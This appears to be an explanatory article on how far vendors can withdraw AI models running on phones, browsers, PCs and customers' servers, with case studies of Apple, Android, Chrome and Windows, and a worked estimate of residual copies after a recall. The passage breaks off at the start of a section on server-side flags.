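# Partial revocability of on-device and on-premises AI models

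## What it means to withdraw a model that runs on someone else's hardware

An AI model is partly revocable if its vendor keeps some power to stop, replace or delete it after delivery, even though the copies run on other people's machines. Such models run on phones, on laptops, in browsers, and on companies' and government agencies' own servers. The vendor has not made them available for anyone to download, but it cannot end them by switching off its own servers because it does not run them.

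The vendor mainly delivers a file. Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a computer runs the model by loading those numbers and using them to calculate an output from each input. Anyone with a usable copy and suitable hardware can do this without the developer's help. The file is easy to move. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on an external drive. Suitable hardware can be harder to get. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 in total, even at reduced numerical precision. But at least one of the smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal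 computer. The cost of hardware therefore prevents most people from running the largest models, but does very little to limit who can run a model small enough for a laptop.

### From the vendor's server to a published file

A hosted model runs on servers that the vendor controls, and users reach it over a network, so the vendor can stop it by closing access. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, *Deployment Corrections*, 2023). Hosting also gives the developer options short of shutdown. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring use, limiting its rate, revoking one user's access, updating the safeguards and investigating abuse. The developer loses all of these options for a downloaded copy.

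Open-weight models are at the other end of the range. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and people can then modify, host and share them where the developer can't see. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible for this reason. The developer can remove the file from its own site, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

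Three kinds of deployment lie in between:

- An on-device model sits and runs on a user's phone, PC or browser, as Google's Gemini Nano does on Android phones.
- An on-premises model is a proprietary model on servers in the customer's own facilities, or on servers reserved for that customer. In the ordinary case these servers keep some network connection to the outside.
- An air-gapped model runs on a customer's servers that have no such connection, so that nothing enters or leaves except by an approved physical or one-way transfer.

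Models that ran on customers' own servers used to be open-weight. In spring 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Google's plan to offer Gemini on customers' premises, including air-gapped sites, as a first for a proprietary frontier model. Google was targeting firms with data they could not move to a cloud. This matters for withdrawal because a customer that wants to keep the vendor away from its data will often keep the vendor away from the model too.

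### Where the idea comes from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) drew the distinction that most later work relies on. A model file is both information that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that does practical work on the right computer. A developer that hosts its model lets others use the tool within set limits and keeps the information to itself. Shevlane called this structured access. A developer that hands over the information cannot later take it back, and the recipient can pass it to others who are less careful.

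Most of Shevlane's chapter argues for hosting, but it also covers what he called local deployment, where the copy runs on the user's hardware. The developer can choose who receives the software and require a licence key, and if the key is time-limited, the developer can later cut the user off. The developer can also train the model to perform well only when it receives a secret key, and keep that key on trusted hardware, or embed the software in equipment that the user cannot easily open, such as a self-driving car. Shevlane expected these measures to be less secure than their hosted equivalents, noted that the developer has no direct way to monitor use, and called the effort "an uphill struggle". He still thought it worth pursuing, since a car cannot rely on a good connection and some developers will have to ship a local copy.

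A year later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers), downloadable, and fully open. At several of these levels, developers can vet who gets access, and they can revoke that access if they also host the model. Solaiman found vetting for downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot monitor this, though vetting still makes access somewhat harder. Weights can also leak during a hosted release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

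On this scale, an on-premises licence is closest to a gated download. An on-device model doesn't fit the scale well, because every owner of the phone has the file but the vendor hasn't invited any of them to extract it and use it elsewhere.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams asked what a developer should do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. They divided "deployment corrections" into five types: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can call the model, removal of capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it. They applied the scheme only to models behind an interface that the developer or another upstream party controls, and judged the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

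Their paper leaves the middle cases mostly unresolved. Where a partner company holds the weights, O'Brien and colleagues want the developer to require the partner to carry out the developer's correction decisions. They also advise developers to keep records of who has full access to a model and where each instance runs. This is sound advice for on-premises licensing too, but the requirement works only if the partner complies. They also rely on cloud companies, which host most large deployments and could enforce a shutdown, but when a customer owns its servers, the developer has no cloud company to call.

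Both 2023 papers have successors. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) places the deployment corrections in a wider security framework and ties them to preset thresholds and continuous logging. *Beyond Release* shifts the focus from what a developer makes available to what people can use in practice. Solaiman and colleagues note that local hosting gives users stable access to the same version with no external dependencies, but leaves the developer able to monitor little or nothing, and that powerful on-device models are hard to monitor. Without external dependencies, the vendor has nothing to cut off. The middle of the scale between closed and open is still thinly described. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* still gives hosted access and API access as its examples.

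### Five separate abilities

Withdrawal power is a vendor's practical ability to act on copies of a model it has already delivered. It is better to split this into five abilities, because a vendor can have some without the others. They are stopping new copies from going out, replacing running copies, disabling them, deleting them, and verifying that any of this has happened.

Stopping new copies is usually the easiest part of withdrawing a model, but it doesn't affect existing copies. Solaiman and colleagues point out that taking weights down from a distribution platform can limit who gets them, but people who have already downloaded the file keep it. Similarly, when a vendor stops selling an on-premises licence, its existing customers still have the model.

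A model can remain on a device after it has been replaced. Google's *About Android AICore* states that AICore, the Android service that manages Gemini Nano, updates the model in the background and keeps the old version alongside the new one for up to three days, so that the phone can go back if the new one fails. This precaution is sensible for ordinary maintenance, but it also means that a version Google needs to remove can stay on the phone for up to three days after its replacement arrives.

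A vendor may also be able to disable a model that it cannot delete. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes operating licences for AI hardware that the hardware checks offline and the licensor renews periodically, over a connection or by physical delivery. When the licence expires, the hardware slows down or shuts off. The weights can remain on the disk and run again under a new licence or on a machine that does not require one. Many such machines exist, since some data-centre chips already in use predate the necessary features.

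Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem". Developers train large models as many instances spread over many chips and save numerous checkpoints along the way, so ordinary training leaves many copies even when no one misbehaves. A developer could erase every copy and still be unable to prove it. Barnett is writing about rival states that must convince each other they have deleted catastrophically dangerous models, and they would demand much stronger proof than a software vendor would. The problem is smaller when the model runs on a customer's servers, but it remains, because a certificate of deletion covers only the copies that the customer knows about and admits to.

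A device can also prove that it has altered a model even if it still holds the old weights. *ZK-APEX* (2025) concerns unlearning, which alters a model so that it no longer reflects particular training data. The user's device produces a cryptographic proof that it has made the alteration, and every later prediction must refer to the certified version, so the verifier can tell which model is answering. The method does not cover physical deletion of the earlier weights.

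Under narrow conditions, an owner can delete part of a deployed model and get proof of the deletion. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design in which the owner places adapters, small add-on files that specialise a base model, inside an enclave, a part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot look into. At the owner's request, the enclave erases the adapters and returns an attestation, a signed report from the hardware, with a mark of revocation. This requires the owner to be able to send a message to the enclave and receive a reply. The report covers only what was inside the enclave, so it is good evidence of withdrawal if the adapters never left in readable form, and weak evidence otherwise.

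### Five questions to ask of any deployment

To judge whether a model could be withdrawn, a reader mostly needs to know five things about the copy.

A vendor that wants to withdraw a model from someone else's hardware needs the cooperation of whoever holds the copies, and it cannot ask for that cooperation if it has lost track of who they are.

Whether a vendor can reach a model on a phone or PC depends heavily on who makes the operating system. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), which treats that maker as a party to trust only in part, observes that a malicious one could read local files, watch the memory and ship a hostile update. The same access lets the maker withdraw a model. A company that only ships a model inside its own app has far less access.

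A vendor that cannot reach a copy of its model may still be able to stop it by withholding something the copy needs to keep running, such as a licence renewal, a decryption key or a setting fetched from the vendor's servers.

If the holder can copy the model elsewhere, anything the vendor does to the original may come too late. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, stresses that protection has to cover both the delivered file and every form the model takes as the phone stores, loads and transforms it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) warns that a fully functional copy can leak from customer-managed infrastructure. One remedy is to lock the model so that its accuracy collapses without a key, but adapting a locked model to a new field often breaks the lock. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a standard that would instead bind the weights to one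 device. Only that device's security hardware could unlock the decryption key, so the encrypted file would be useless elsewhere, and a copied licence would fail because it names the wrong hardware. This protection depends on how secure that hardware is.

After withdrawing a model, a vendor may not learn that a copy is still running or has turned up somewhere else. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), central monitoring is generally impossible for open-weight models. Watermarks in the weights help somewhat, since *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that they can identify a copy even after someone has modified it. But somebody has to find the copy first, and recognising it on someone else's server doesn't give the vendor a way to stop it.

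The usual answers differ by deployment, and in the three middle rows the vendor's design and contract can shift them.

| Deployment | Who holds the copy? | Can the vendor reach it? | Does it need the vendor to keep running? | Can the holder copy it out? | Would the vendor know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The vendor | Yes | Yes, for every request | Users hold no copy | Yes |
| On-device | The device's owner | Through updates, when the device is online | Usually not | With skill, unless hardware guards the weights | Only what the device reports |
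| On-premises, connected | The customer | As far as the contract and the network allow | Only if the vendor built in a licence or key | Yes, unless hardware guards the weights | Only what the servers report |
| Air-gapped | The customer | Only by an approved transfer | Only if a licence or key can expire offline | Yes, unless hardware guards the weights | Only if the customer tells it |
| Open-weight | Anyone | No | No | Yes | Rarely |

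## Removing or replacing a model built into a phone, PC or browser

Phones, PCs and browsers that come with a language model normally hold one copy that all apps share. An app that needs a summary sends the text to a system service, which runs the model and returns the result, so the app never holds the weights. Apple, Google and Microsoft all chose this design. It saves storage, and the company that maintains the system has only one file to replace on each device. A replacement then affects every app that uses the model, including apps whose developers had no say in it.

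Apple's operating systems, Android, Chrome and Windows differ in what fetches the file, what makes it change and how easily the owner can refuse.

### Apple: the model changes with the operating system

On Apple devices, the shared model is part of the operating system, and developers use it through a programming interface, the Foundation Models framework. Apple's developer guide *Foundation Models adapter training* lists the range of system versions for each model version. An owner gets a new model by installing a system update and can keep the old one by delaying the update.

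The guide doesn't state whether Apple can also change the model between system updates. It lists two beta versions of the toolkit that developers use to make adapters, the second with a new version of the base model, followed by one full version, 26.0.0, for iOS 26 and the matching systems for Macs, iPads and the Vision Pro headset. An adapter no longer fits once the base model changes, so a single toolkit for the whole line suggests that Apple didn't change the model after the full release. Apple may still have a faster route for emergencies, but without evidence of one, anybody planning to withdraw a model from iPhones should allow the time that a system release takes.

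When Apple does change the model, app developers who use adapters have to redo their work. Apple's adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model unchanged and trains small matrices added throughout the network. These matrices are trained to work with one version of the base model, so for a new version the developer has to download the new toolkit, retrain the adapter on a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with a graphics processor, and test it again for quality and safety. The developer then puts the adapter, a file of about 160 MB, on a server so that each phone can download the version that matches its system. Users who haven't updated still need the old adapter, so the developer has to maintain several at once. An app without an adapter keeps running through a model change, but the new model may respond differently to its prompts.

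Apple has since ended support for adapters. The company is "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27", according to a reply in the *Adapter Training Toolkit* thread on its forum. The developer guide now describes version 26.0.0 of the toolkit as the last release and incompatible with the 27 systems. An adapter made for iOS 26 should keep working on a phone that stays on iOS 26. On iOS 27, the app must either use the base model, helped by better prompts or tool calling (letting the model query an outside service), or send its requests to a model on a server.

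Apple retired a whole class of specialised models called adapters without deleting any of them. It changed the base model and stopped supplying the tools to make new adapters, and the old ones stop working as people upgrade. Withdrawing a base model also disables every adapter that other companies built on it. This method is a poor way to handle urgent safety problems because it has no effect on people who decline the upgrade.

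Apple describes its five newest models, the third generation, as "custom-built in collaboration with Google", though the extent of Google's role is unclear. Two of the five run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, keeps them in the device's flash storage, and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. It runs only on Apple's most capable hardware.

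Google's role is clearest on the server side, where the largest model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud. Apple says all five models began from a common foundation and that it trained them on TPUs, a type of AI chip that Google designs. It doesn't say whose foundation that was or whether any of the five derives from Google's Gemini. It also describes no role for Google in delivering or updating the on-device models. If Apple's contract with Google lets Google demand a withdrawal, Apple would presumably have to carry it out.

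### Android: a system service fetches the model

AICore manages Gemini Nano but has no direct internet access. Its requests, including model downloads, go through a separate component called Private Compute Services, whose source code is public. Apps such as the Gboard keyboard and the Pixel voice recorder call AICore, which handles the model's first download and later updates. The model is easier to withdraw because it arrives separately from Android updates, which many phones get late or not at all.

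Google limits which software packages can connect to AICore, and it can change the list of exceptions only through a full over-the-air Android update. If Google wanted to stop the model by removing a package from that list, it would have to wait for phones to install the update, so replacing the model is likely to be quicker.

When Google replaces a model, it keeps the old version on the phone for up to three days as a fallback. If Google were withdrawing that version for safety reasons, a fault in the replacement would bring the old one back. Google would need a way to stop phones from returning to a withdrawn version. It may have one, but its public description of AICore doesn't mention it.

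That description doesn't include instructions for refusing an update either. In practice, owners can refuse updates and keep the current model for as long as the phone stays offline, because AICore's summaries and smart replies also work in airplane mode.

### Chrome: updates at start-up and deletion without notice

Google has published more about the model in Chrome than about the one in Android. *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (Google, 2025) covers the model file's full life cycle. The first download normally starts when a website or other web software calls one of Chrome's built-in AI functions, for example to summarise a page. Chrome then runs a small test program to estimate the speed of the computer's graphics processor. It downloads a larger version of Gemini Nano (for example, 4 billion parameters) on a fast machine and a smaller version (for example, 2 billion) on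 a slower machine. Some computers without a suitable graphics processor can run the model on their main processor, and the rest get no model.

After that, Chrome checks for a new model each time the browser starts. It downloads the new version in the background while the old one keeps working, then swaps them without a restart. The next request goes to the new model. The only disruption is that a prompt running during the swap may fail.

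Chrome checks for new adapters every day, whether or not the browser has restarted. Its proofreading function relies on an adapter, so Google could correct a fault in that adapter within about a day on any connected computer. But a fix to the base model has to wait until the browser restarts, and some people leave their browser open for weeks.

Every update is a complete download, because the weights can differ so much between versions that sending only the changes would save little. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Chrome requires about 20 GB of free space for the first download of a model that takes up about 4 GB. Chrome drops this check when a model is already installed, so a nearly full disk needn't block a replacement. It still applies the other download conditions to updates, including an unmetered internet connection, so a laptop that connects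 only through a phone's data plan might keep the old model.

Chrome can also delete the model without installing another. It does so when free disk space falls too low, when a company's IT policy disables the feature, or when the user has not met other eligibility conditions for 30 days. Those conditions can include whether anything has used the AI functions and whether the device is capable enough. Chrome can delete the model at any time, even while the model is answering a prompt, and doesn't download it again until an application requests it. Adapters can stay on the disk for another 30 days, but they don't work without the base model.

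None of those triggers is a recall. Google could presumably remove the model by changing the eligibility conditions so that no device qualifies, but under its published rule the model would then stay for 30 days. Sending a harmless replacement would be much faster, because each browser would pick it up after its next start. A company can act without Google by setting the policy that disables the model on its own PCs.

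Checking the result is harder. A person can look up the installed version on one of Chrome's internal diagnostic pages, but a website can't get it from the browser. If Google announced that a version was unsafe, the developer of a site that uses Gemini Nano would have no direct way to tell which visitors still had it.

### The dispute over silent downloads

In May 2026 many people learned that Chrome had put a 4 GB file on their computers, after the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained about it in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. On 23 April he had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated survey of websites, and no one had used the profile by hand. The next day, according to the Mac's log of file changes, Chrome created a folder called OptGuideOnDeviceModel, unpacked the download elsewhere, and moved a file called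 weights.bin into the folder, all in 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reported that a journalist then found the same file on another Mac.

Hanff's log is good evidence that nobody at the computer asked for the model, but weaker evidence of what triggered the download. Hanff attributes it to a setting for background downloads that Google had switched on for his profile. But Google had explained in 2025 that a website can start the download by calling an AI function. On a fresh profile with scam detection active, a website may start it just by checking whether the model is available. Hanff's script was loading websites at the time, so one of them could have started the download without any action by the user.

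People who deleted the file by hand found that Chrome downloaded it again. Hanff reported on That Privacy Guy that Chrome keeps a separate record of the installation and downloads the weights again the next time Google's server marks the profile as eligible. He argued that the downloads broke European privacy law. Google doesn't publish how many devices receive the model, but Hanff estimated that delivering it once to 100 million devices, the lowest of his three assumptions, would mean transferring 400 petabytes. An emergency replacement would require transferring as much data again, which gives Google a reason to first try a fix that needs less data.

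In a statement carried by 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI*, Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model supports security features such as scam detection, and that Chrome removes it when the device runs short of resources. Google also said that in February it had begun rolling out a setting to turn off and remove the model. The setting was in Canary, Chrome's earliest test version, by January, according to ARY News' *New Google Chrome setting lets you remove on-device AI for scam detection*. It had not reached everyone by May; 9to5Google found it on a Windows PC but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome.

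Google then rewrote its help page between 29 July and 1 August. Digital Trends' *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation* reports that the new text describes the "On-device AI" switch as the only supported way for a user to manage the model downloads. Deleting the files by hand doesn't stop Chrome from downloading them again. Turning the switch off removes the files, disables the features that need them, and prevents further downloads unless the user turns it back on. Each user has to do this on each device, while IT administrators have a separate control through company policy.

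Chrome can install a new model on a computer in 15 minutes without asking the user. Users objected to these silent installs, but a vendor needs them to withdraw a model quickly. Chrome's off switch deletes the model files from Chrome's folder as well as stopping updates. If it only stopped updates, users who opted out would keep an old model that Google could no longer replace. A copy made beforehand would still survive.

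### Windows: frequent replacements and a token for apps

Phi Silica is the language model that Microsoft builds into Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows 11 machines with a processor designed for AI work. It takes up more than 2.5 GB, according to Punto Informatico's *Windows 11 avrà un pulsante per disinstallare i modelli AI*. Windows Update delivers the model, which has its own entry on the AI Components settings page.

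Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026), the notice for the August 2026 version of Phi Silica for Intel machines, describes how Windows Update automatically downloads and installs the new version, which replaces the last one. Microsoft does this often. The notices for the January version (Microsoft, 2026) and the April version (Microsoft's *KB5090934*) each name the package being replaced, and the three notices together point to at least five versions for Intel machines between January and August. In 2025, Microsoft released new versions on 25 April, 28 May and 26 June. On the last two dates it issued three Phi Silica packages, apparently because different processors need different ones, and a withdrawal would have to cover them all.

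A PC can't install a Phi Silica update until it has the latest cumulative update, the regular bundle of Windows fixes. Owners can also pause updates, and Microsoft's *Windows AI API troubleshooting* advises developers to check whether updates are paused when the model doesn't work.

In 2026 testers found a hidden settings page with a button for owners to uninstall AI models in an experimental version of Windows 11. Kundu reported in *Windows 11 may soon let you uninstall the AI models* that the button worked only for Phi Silica and that testers had to enable the page themselves. The button then appeared in Release Preview builds, the last stage of testing before general release, according to Brink in *Uninstall AI Components on Windows 11 PC*. Removing the model requires administrator rights and a restart.

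An app might bring back a model that the owner has uninstalled. The sample code in Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* checks whether the model is ready and, if it isn't, requests that Windows make it ready. Microsoft itself documents replacing Phi Silica with a new version, and its update notices don't describe deleting the model from a PC without sending a new one.

Microsoft can also refuse individual apps access to Phi Silica. It tells developers in a tutorial that the model's programming interface is a Limited Access Feature, which they must request a token to unlock. According to Microsoft's *LimitedAccessFeatures Class*, the company must give explicit permission and issue a feature identifier and a token. The app submits both to Microsoft in an authorisation request and can't use the feature without them. One reason Microsoft gives for such restrictions is that malicious apps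 might abuse a feature that also has legitimate uses.

So Microsoft can withhold access from a new app, but it is less clear that it can take access away from an existing one. Microsoft describes how to get a token but not how to cancel one, or what happens if the PC is offline when the app makes its request. A refusal also stops only that app, and the model remains on the PC for other software.

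Developers have also been able to avoid the token by using experimental releases of Microsoft's development kit, which didn't require one. Microsoft recommended this in its troubleshooting advice for developers who had trouble with tokens. It doesn't support apps built on those releases in production or allow them in its store. Those rules limit how widely such an app can spread, but they don't prevent it from running the model on a PC where someone has installed it.

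Adapters for Phi Silica depend on the model version much as Apple's did. In Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica*, the developer selects the latest version of the model before training. Microsoft warns that system updates can change how the model behaves, and suggests retraining or updating the adapter when that happens. Because a new base model arrives every month or two, a developer may have to check the adapter that often.

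### Turning off a feature and leaving the model in place

A vendor can also leave the weights alone and switch off the feature that uses them. Apple did this with its summaries of news notifications, which arrived with iOS 18.1 and condensed several alerts into a line or two. iDrop News' *Apple Shuts Down AI News Summaries in Third iOS 18.3 Beta* reports that the BBC complained in December 2024, after iOS 18.2 extended Apple's AI features to British English. A summary of BBC news had falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Willison (2024) noted this error on 14 December, along with another in which the feature turned a *New York Times* alert about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

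Apple first responded in January by promising that an update in the coming weeks would label AI summaries more clearly, according to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*. A week later, Apple told Silicon Republic (2025) that summaries for news and entertainment apps would be "temporarily unavailable" in the latest test version of iOS 18.3. Willison recorded the decision on 16 January 2025.

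At least 33 days therefore passed between the complaint and the removal, which at first reached only people running the test version. Everyone else had to wait for the finished iOS 18.3. Apple spent part of that time trying to keep the feature, so the delay doesn't show how fast it could have acted. But because Apple removed the feature through a system update, it would have had to wait for the next release even if it had decided immediately.

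In its statement, Apple withdrew notification summaries for only one category of apps. It didn't remove the model behind them, which Willison understood to be Apple's own on-device model with 3 billion parameters. Deleting that model would also have disabled any other features that used it.

A server-side flag lets the vendor turn off a feature without waiting for a software release. The feature checks a named setting before it runs, and the device periodically fetches current settings from the vendor's servers and stores them. To withdraw the feature, the vendor changes the setting on its server, and each device turns the feature off after its next fetch. The vendor can limit the change to one phone model, one country or a small test group, and can reverse it just as quickly if the withdrawal was a mistake. Changing a flag sends very little data, whereas replacing the model in Chrome means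 sending about 4 GB to each computer.

The method fails on a device that stays offline, because the device keeps using the last setting it stored. It also works only with software that checks the flag, so someone who loads the weights into a different program can ignore it.

Chrome uses flags of this kind to deliver Gemini Nano. According to That Privacy Guy, one flag in the profile that Hanff examined controlled both the background download and whether the on-device AI settings appeared. This could explain why two computers with the same version of Chrome didn't both show the off switch, since Google can turn a flag on for some users before others. Google could presumably stop further background downloads by turning that flag off, but copies already on people's disks would remain until Chrome's deletion rules applied to them.

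Google's removal of Take a Message from older Pixel phones in January 2026 may be another example, although the company didn't say how it removed the feature. Take a Message records callers when their calls are missed or declined, and shows a live transcript. It runs entirely on the device, according to Google's *Take a Message combines the best of Call Screen and Call Notes*. Over several months, some users reported that callers could hear sound from the phone owner's surroundings while leaving a message.

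Android Authority's *Weird bug on Pixel's Phone app might be leaking your audio* (2026) covered the problem on 22 January. By 28 January, months after the first complaints, Google had confirmed the problem and announced that it was disabling Take a Message and the newer version of Call Screen on the Pixel 4 and Pixel 5 series. Android Authority's *Google disables Take a Message on some Pixel phones* noted that Google gave no date for the feature's return.

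Li notes in *Google confirms 'Take a Message' microphone bug, disabling on old Pixel phones* that these phones no longer receive Android updates. Google must therefore have disabled the feature another way, possibly through a server-side flag or an update to the Phone app, which contains the feature and which Google can update separately from Android. Apple's method in the notification case would not have worked on these phones.

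Google decided how far to withdraw the feature based on its own diagnosis. Android Central's *Google disables Take a Message on older Pixel phones* reported complaints about phones from the Pixel 4 to the Pixel 10. Google confirmed the fault only on a "very small subset" of Pixel 4 and Pixel 5 devices, and left the feature running on newer phones. Outsiders had little means of checking that diagnosis. Li's colleagues tried to reproduce the fault on a Pixel 4a and failed.

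Google announced the end of two features and didn't mention removing any model. It had a reason to keep at least one, because it left the older forms of Call Screen working on the affected phones, and on the Pixel 10, Call Screen uses the same spam-detection model as Take a Message. The reported fault was in how the phone handled microphone sound, so switching off the feature was enough to stop it. If the fault had been in the weights, switching off the feature would have left the faulty model on the phone, where another feature could still have used it.

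## How many devices a withdrawal reaches

When a vendor sends out a replacement model, some devices install it overnight, others take months, and some never get it. The vendor can't count the residual copies, those that still run after it has tried every means of withdrawing them, because a device that missed the update may not have contacted the vendor. But it can estimate their number by sorting the devices into groups and considering how quickly the withdrawal reaches each group.

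Five groups cover most cases:

- devices that update automatically
- devices that update late, usually because the owner keeps postponing it
- devices on which the owner or an administrator has blocked updates
- devices past the end of support, for which the maker no longer issues updates
- devices that stay offline

Some devices fit two descriptions. For example, an old tablet in a cabin without internet is both past support and offline. The vendor should count such a device once, under whichever obstacle is harder to remove.

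The share of devices that still run the old model is then:

**R(t) = Σ sᵢ × (1 − Fᵢ(t))**

Here t is the number of days since the vendor released the withdrawal, and i labels the groups. The share of all devices that belong to group i is sᵢ, so the five shares add up to 1. Fᵢ(t) is the fraction of group i that the withdrawal has reached by day t, and 1 − Fᵢ(t) is the fraction it has not reached. Σ means that we add the products for all five groups. Multiplying R(t) by the total number of devices gives the number of residual copies on them.

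The meaning of "reached" depends on the withdrawal method. For a replacement, it should mean that the old model is gone. Android keeps the old version for a while as a fallback, so a phone that installed the replacement yesterday may not count yet. For a server-side flag, "reached" means only that the feature is off.

### How quickly people update

Apple publishes the most useful figures here because its model comes with the operating system. It released iOS 26 on 15 September 2025. After 150 days, 66% of all iPhones and 74% of those introduced in the last four years were running it, according to 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026). By 7 June 2026, day 265, the shares had risen to 79% and 86%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026).

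In February, 24% of iPhones ran iOS 18, the previous version, and 10% ran something older, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 26 adoption rate isn't the crisis some analysts are portraying* (2026). By June, those shares had fallen to 14% and 7%, according to iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones* (2026). Phones one version behind kept updating, but far fewer of the older ones did. AppleInsider notes that some older hardware can't run the newest release.

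Figures for the first weeks are much less reliable. *iOS 27 přebírá vedení* (Vaculík, 2026) uses data from the analytics company TelemetryDeck to put iOS 27, which Apple released in September, on 60.7% of iPhones on 3 December. It reports a rise of 24.3 points in about a month, which implies roughly 36% in early November. But *Analýza rozšíření iOS 27* (Dotekománie, 2026), published on the same site at the start of November and also using TelemetryDeck's data, gave only 16.3%, possibly because it used an older monthly average. Counts by companies other than Apple have been wrong before. In January, the web-analytics company StatCounter found that it had been badly undercounting iOS 26 and corrected its figure to 52.6%, according to Cult of Mac.

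The available figures for the first ten days after a release are years old. Statista's *iOS 12 Adoption Trails Previous Versions* reports that 21% of users had installed iOS 12 ten days after its release in 2018, compared with 29% for iOS 11 a year earlier and more than 60% for iOS 7 in 2013. Elmer-DeWitt's *Mixpanel* (2013), an article in Fortune, put iOS 7 at 71% after 27 days. iOS 26 hadn't reached that level after 150 days, although the two counts use different methods.

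These figures are all for yearly upgrades, and an urgent withdrawal could go faster. Apple could perhaps put a replacement model in a small security fix, which people may accept more readily than a whole new operating system.

Apple's figures also leave out devices that matter here. Apple counted only devices that "transacted" on the App Store on a single day. Pixel Envy's *Apple Updates Its Own iOS Version Figures* (2026) notes that the meaning of "transacted" isn't entirely clear, but it must exclude phones that were offline all day.

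Google's guides to Gemini Nano explain how updates arrive, but not what share of devices has installed them. Android adoption figures would be a poor substitute because AICore fetches its models separately, so a phone with an old Android version can still have a new model. Android 17, for example, was on less than 1% of phones in November, according to Dotekománie, but that figure doesn't show how many phones had a new model.

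### A worked example for 100 million devices

Suppose a vendor has to replace a model on 100 million phones of mixed ages, and the model changes only with a system update. The table gives an assumed share and three assumed values of F for each group. The notes below identify which assumptions follow published figures.

| Group | Share (s) | F, day 7 | F, day 30 | F, day 180 | Left, day 7 | Left, day 30 | Left, day 180 |
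|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 35m | 25m | 0 |
| Late | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 30m | 27m | 15m |
| Blocked | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 10m | 10m | 8m |
| Past support | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7m | 7m | 7m |
| Offline | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3m | 3m | 3m |
| **All** | **1.00** | | | | **85m** | **72m** | **33m** |

For day 30, the formula gives 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.07 × 1 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.72, or 72 million phones.

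The day 180 values match Apple's official figures, which give about 69% on a straight line between 66% on day 150 and 79% on day 265. Apple can't count phones that stay offline, so the comparison excludes them. The example updates 67 million of the other 97 million phones, which is also 69%. The day 7 values are based on iOS 12, which reached 21% after ten days, suggesting about 15% after seven. The day 30 value is a guess between the day 7 value and the 36% that Vaculík's figures imply for early November. The 7% figure for phones past support is the share of iPhones that ran something older than iOS 18 in June. It is only a rough guide, since some of those owners could have updated but chose not to, and some phones on iOS 18 can't update any further.

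After a week the vendor has reached only 15 million phones, but most of the remaining 85 million will update if it waits or sends reminders. By day 180, more than half of the 33 million phones left are blocked, no longer supported or offline, and reminders do little to get those updated. To reach more of them, the vendor would have to persuade administrators to lift their blocks, or make a special update for old phones.

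The example may be too pessimistic for today's phones, because the ones that can run a language model tend to be recent. Apple's figures for iPhones introduced in the last four years give about 77% on day 180 by the same method, which would leave about 25 million phones instead of 33 million. But the phones that carry a model today will age, and if their owners keep them, the share past support will rise.

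The offline share is the hardest number to find out, and a mistake in it matters more over time. If the vendor wrongly puts one million offline phones in the automatic group, its estimate of how many phones haven't updated by day 7 is too low by only 0.3 million, because most automatic phones haven't updated by then either. By day 180 the estimate is too low by the full million.

R(t) also has a floor, because the 10 million phones that are past support or offline still have the old model even if every late and blocked phone eventually updates. That number falls only as people stop using those phones. Vaculík found iOS 15 still on 0.2% of iPhones, the same share as a month earlier, and thinks their owners would have to buy a newer phone to run a later version.

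### The same withdrawal with a server-side flag

Suppose the vendor turns the feature off with a server-side flag instead. The groups and their shares stay the same, but every value of F is now an assumption, because published adoption figures count installed systems and don't show how quickly phones fetch new settings.

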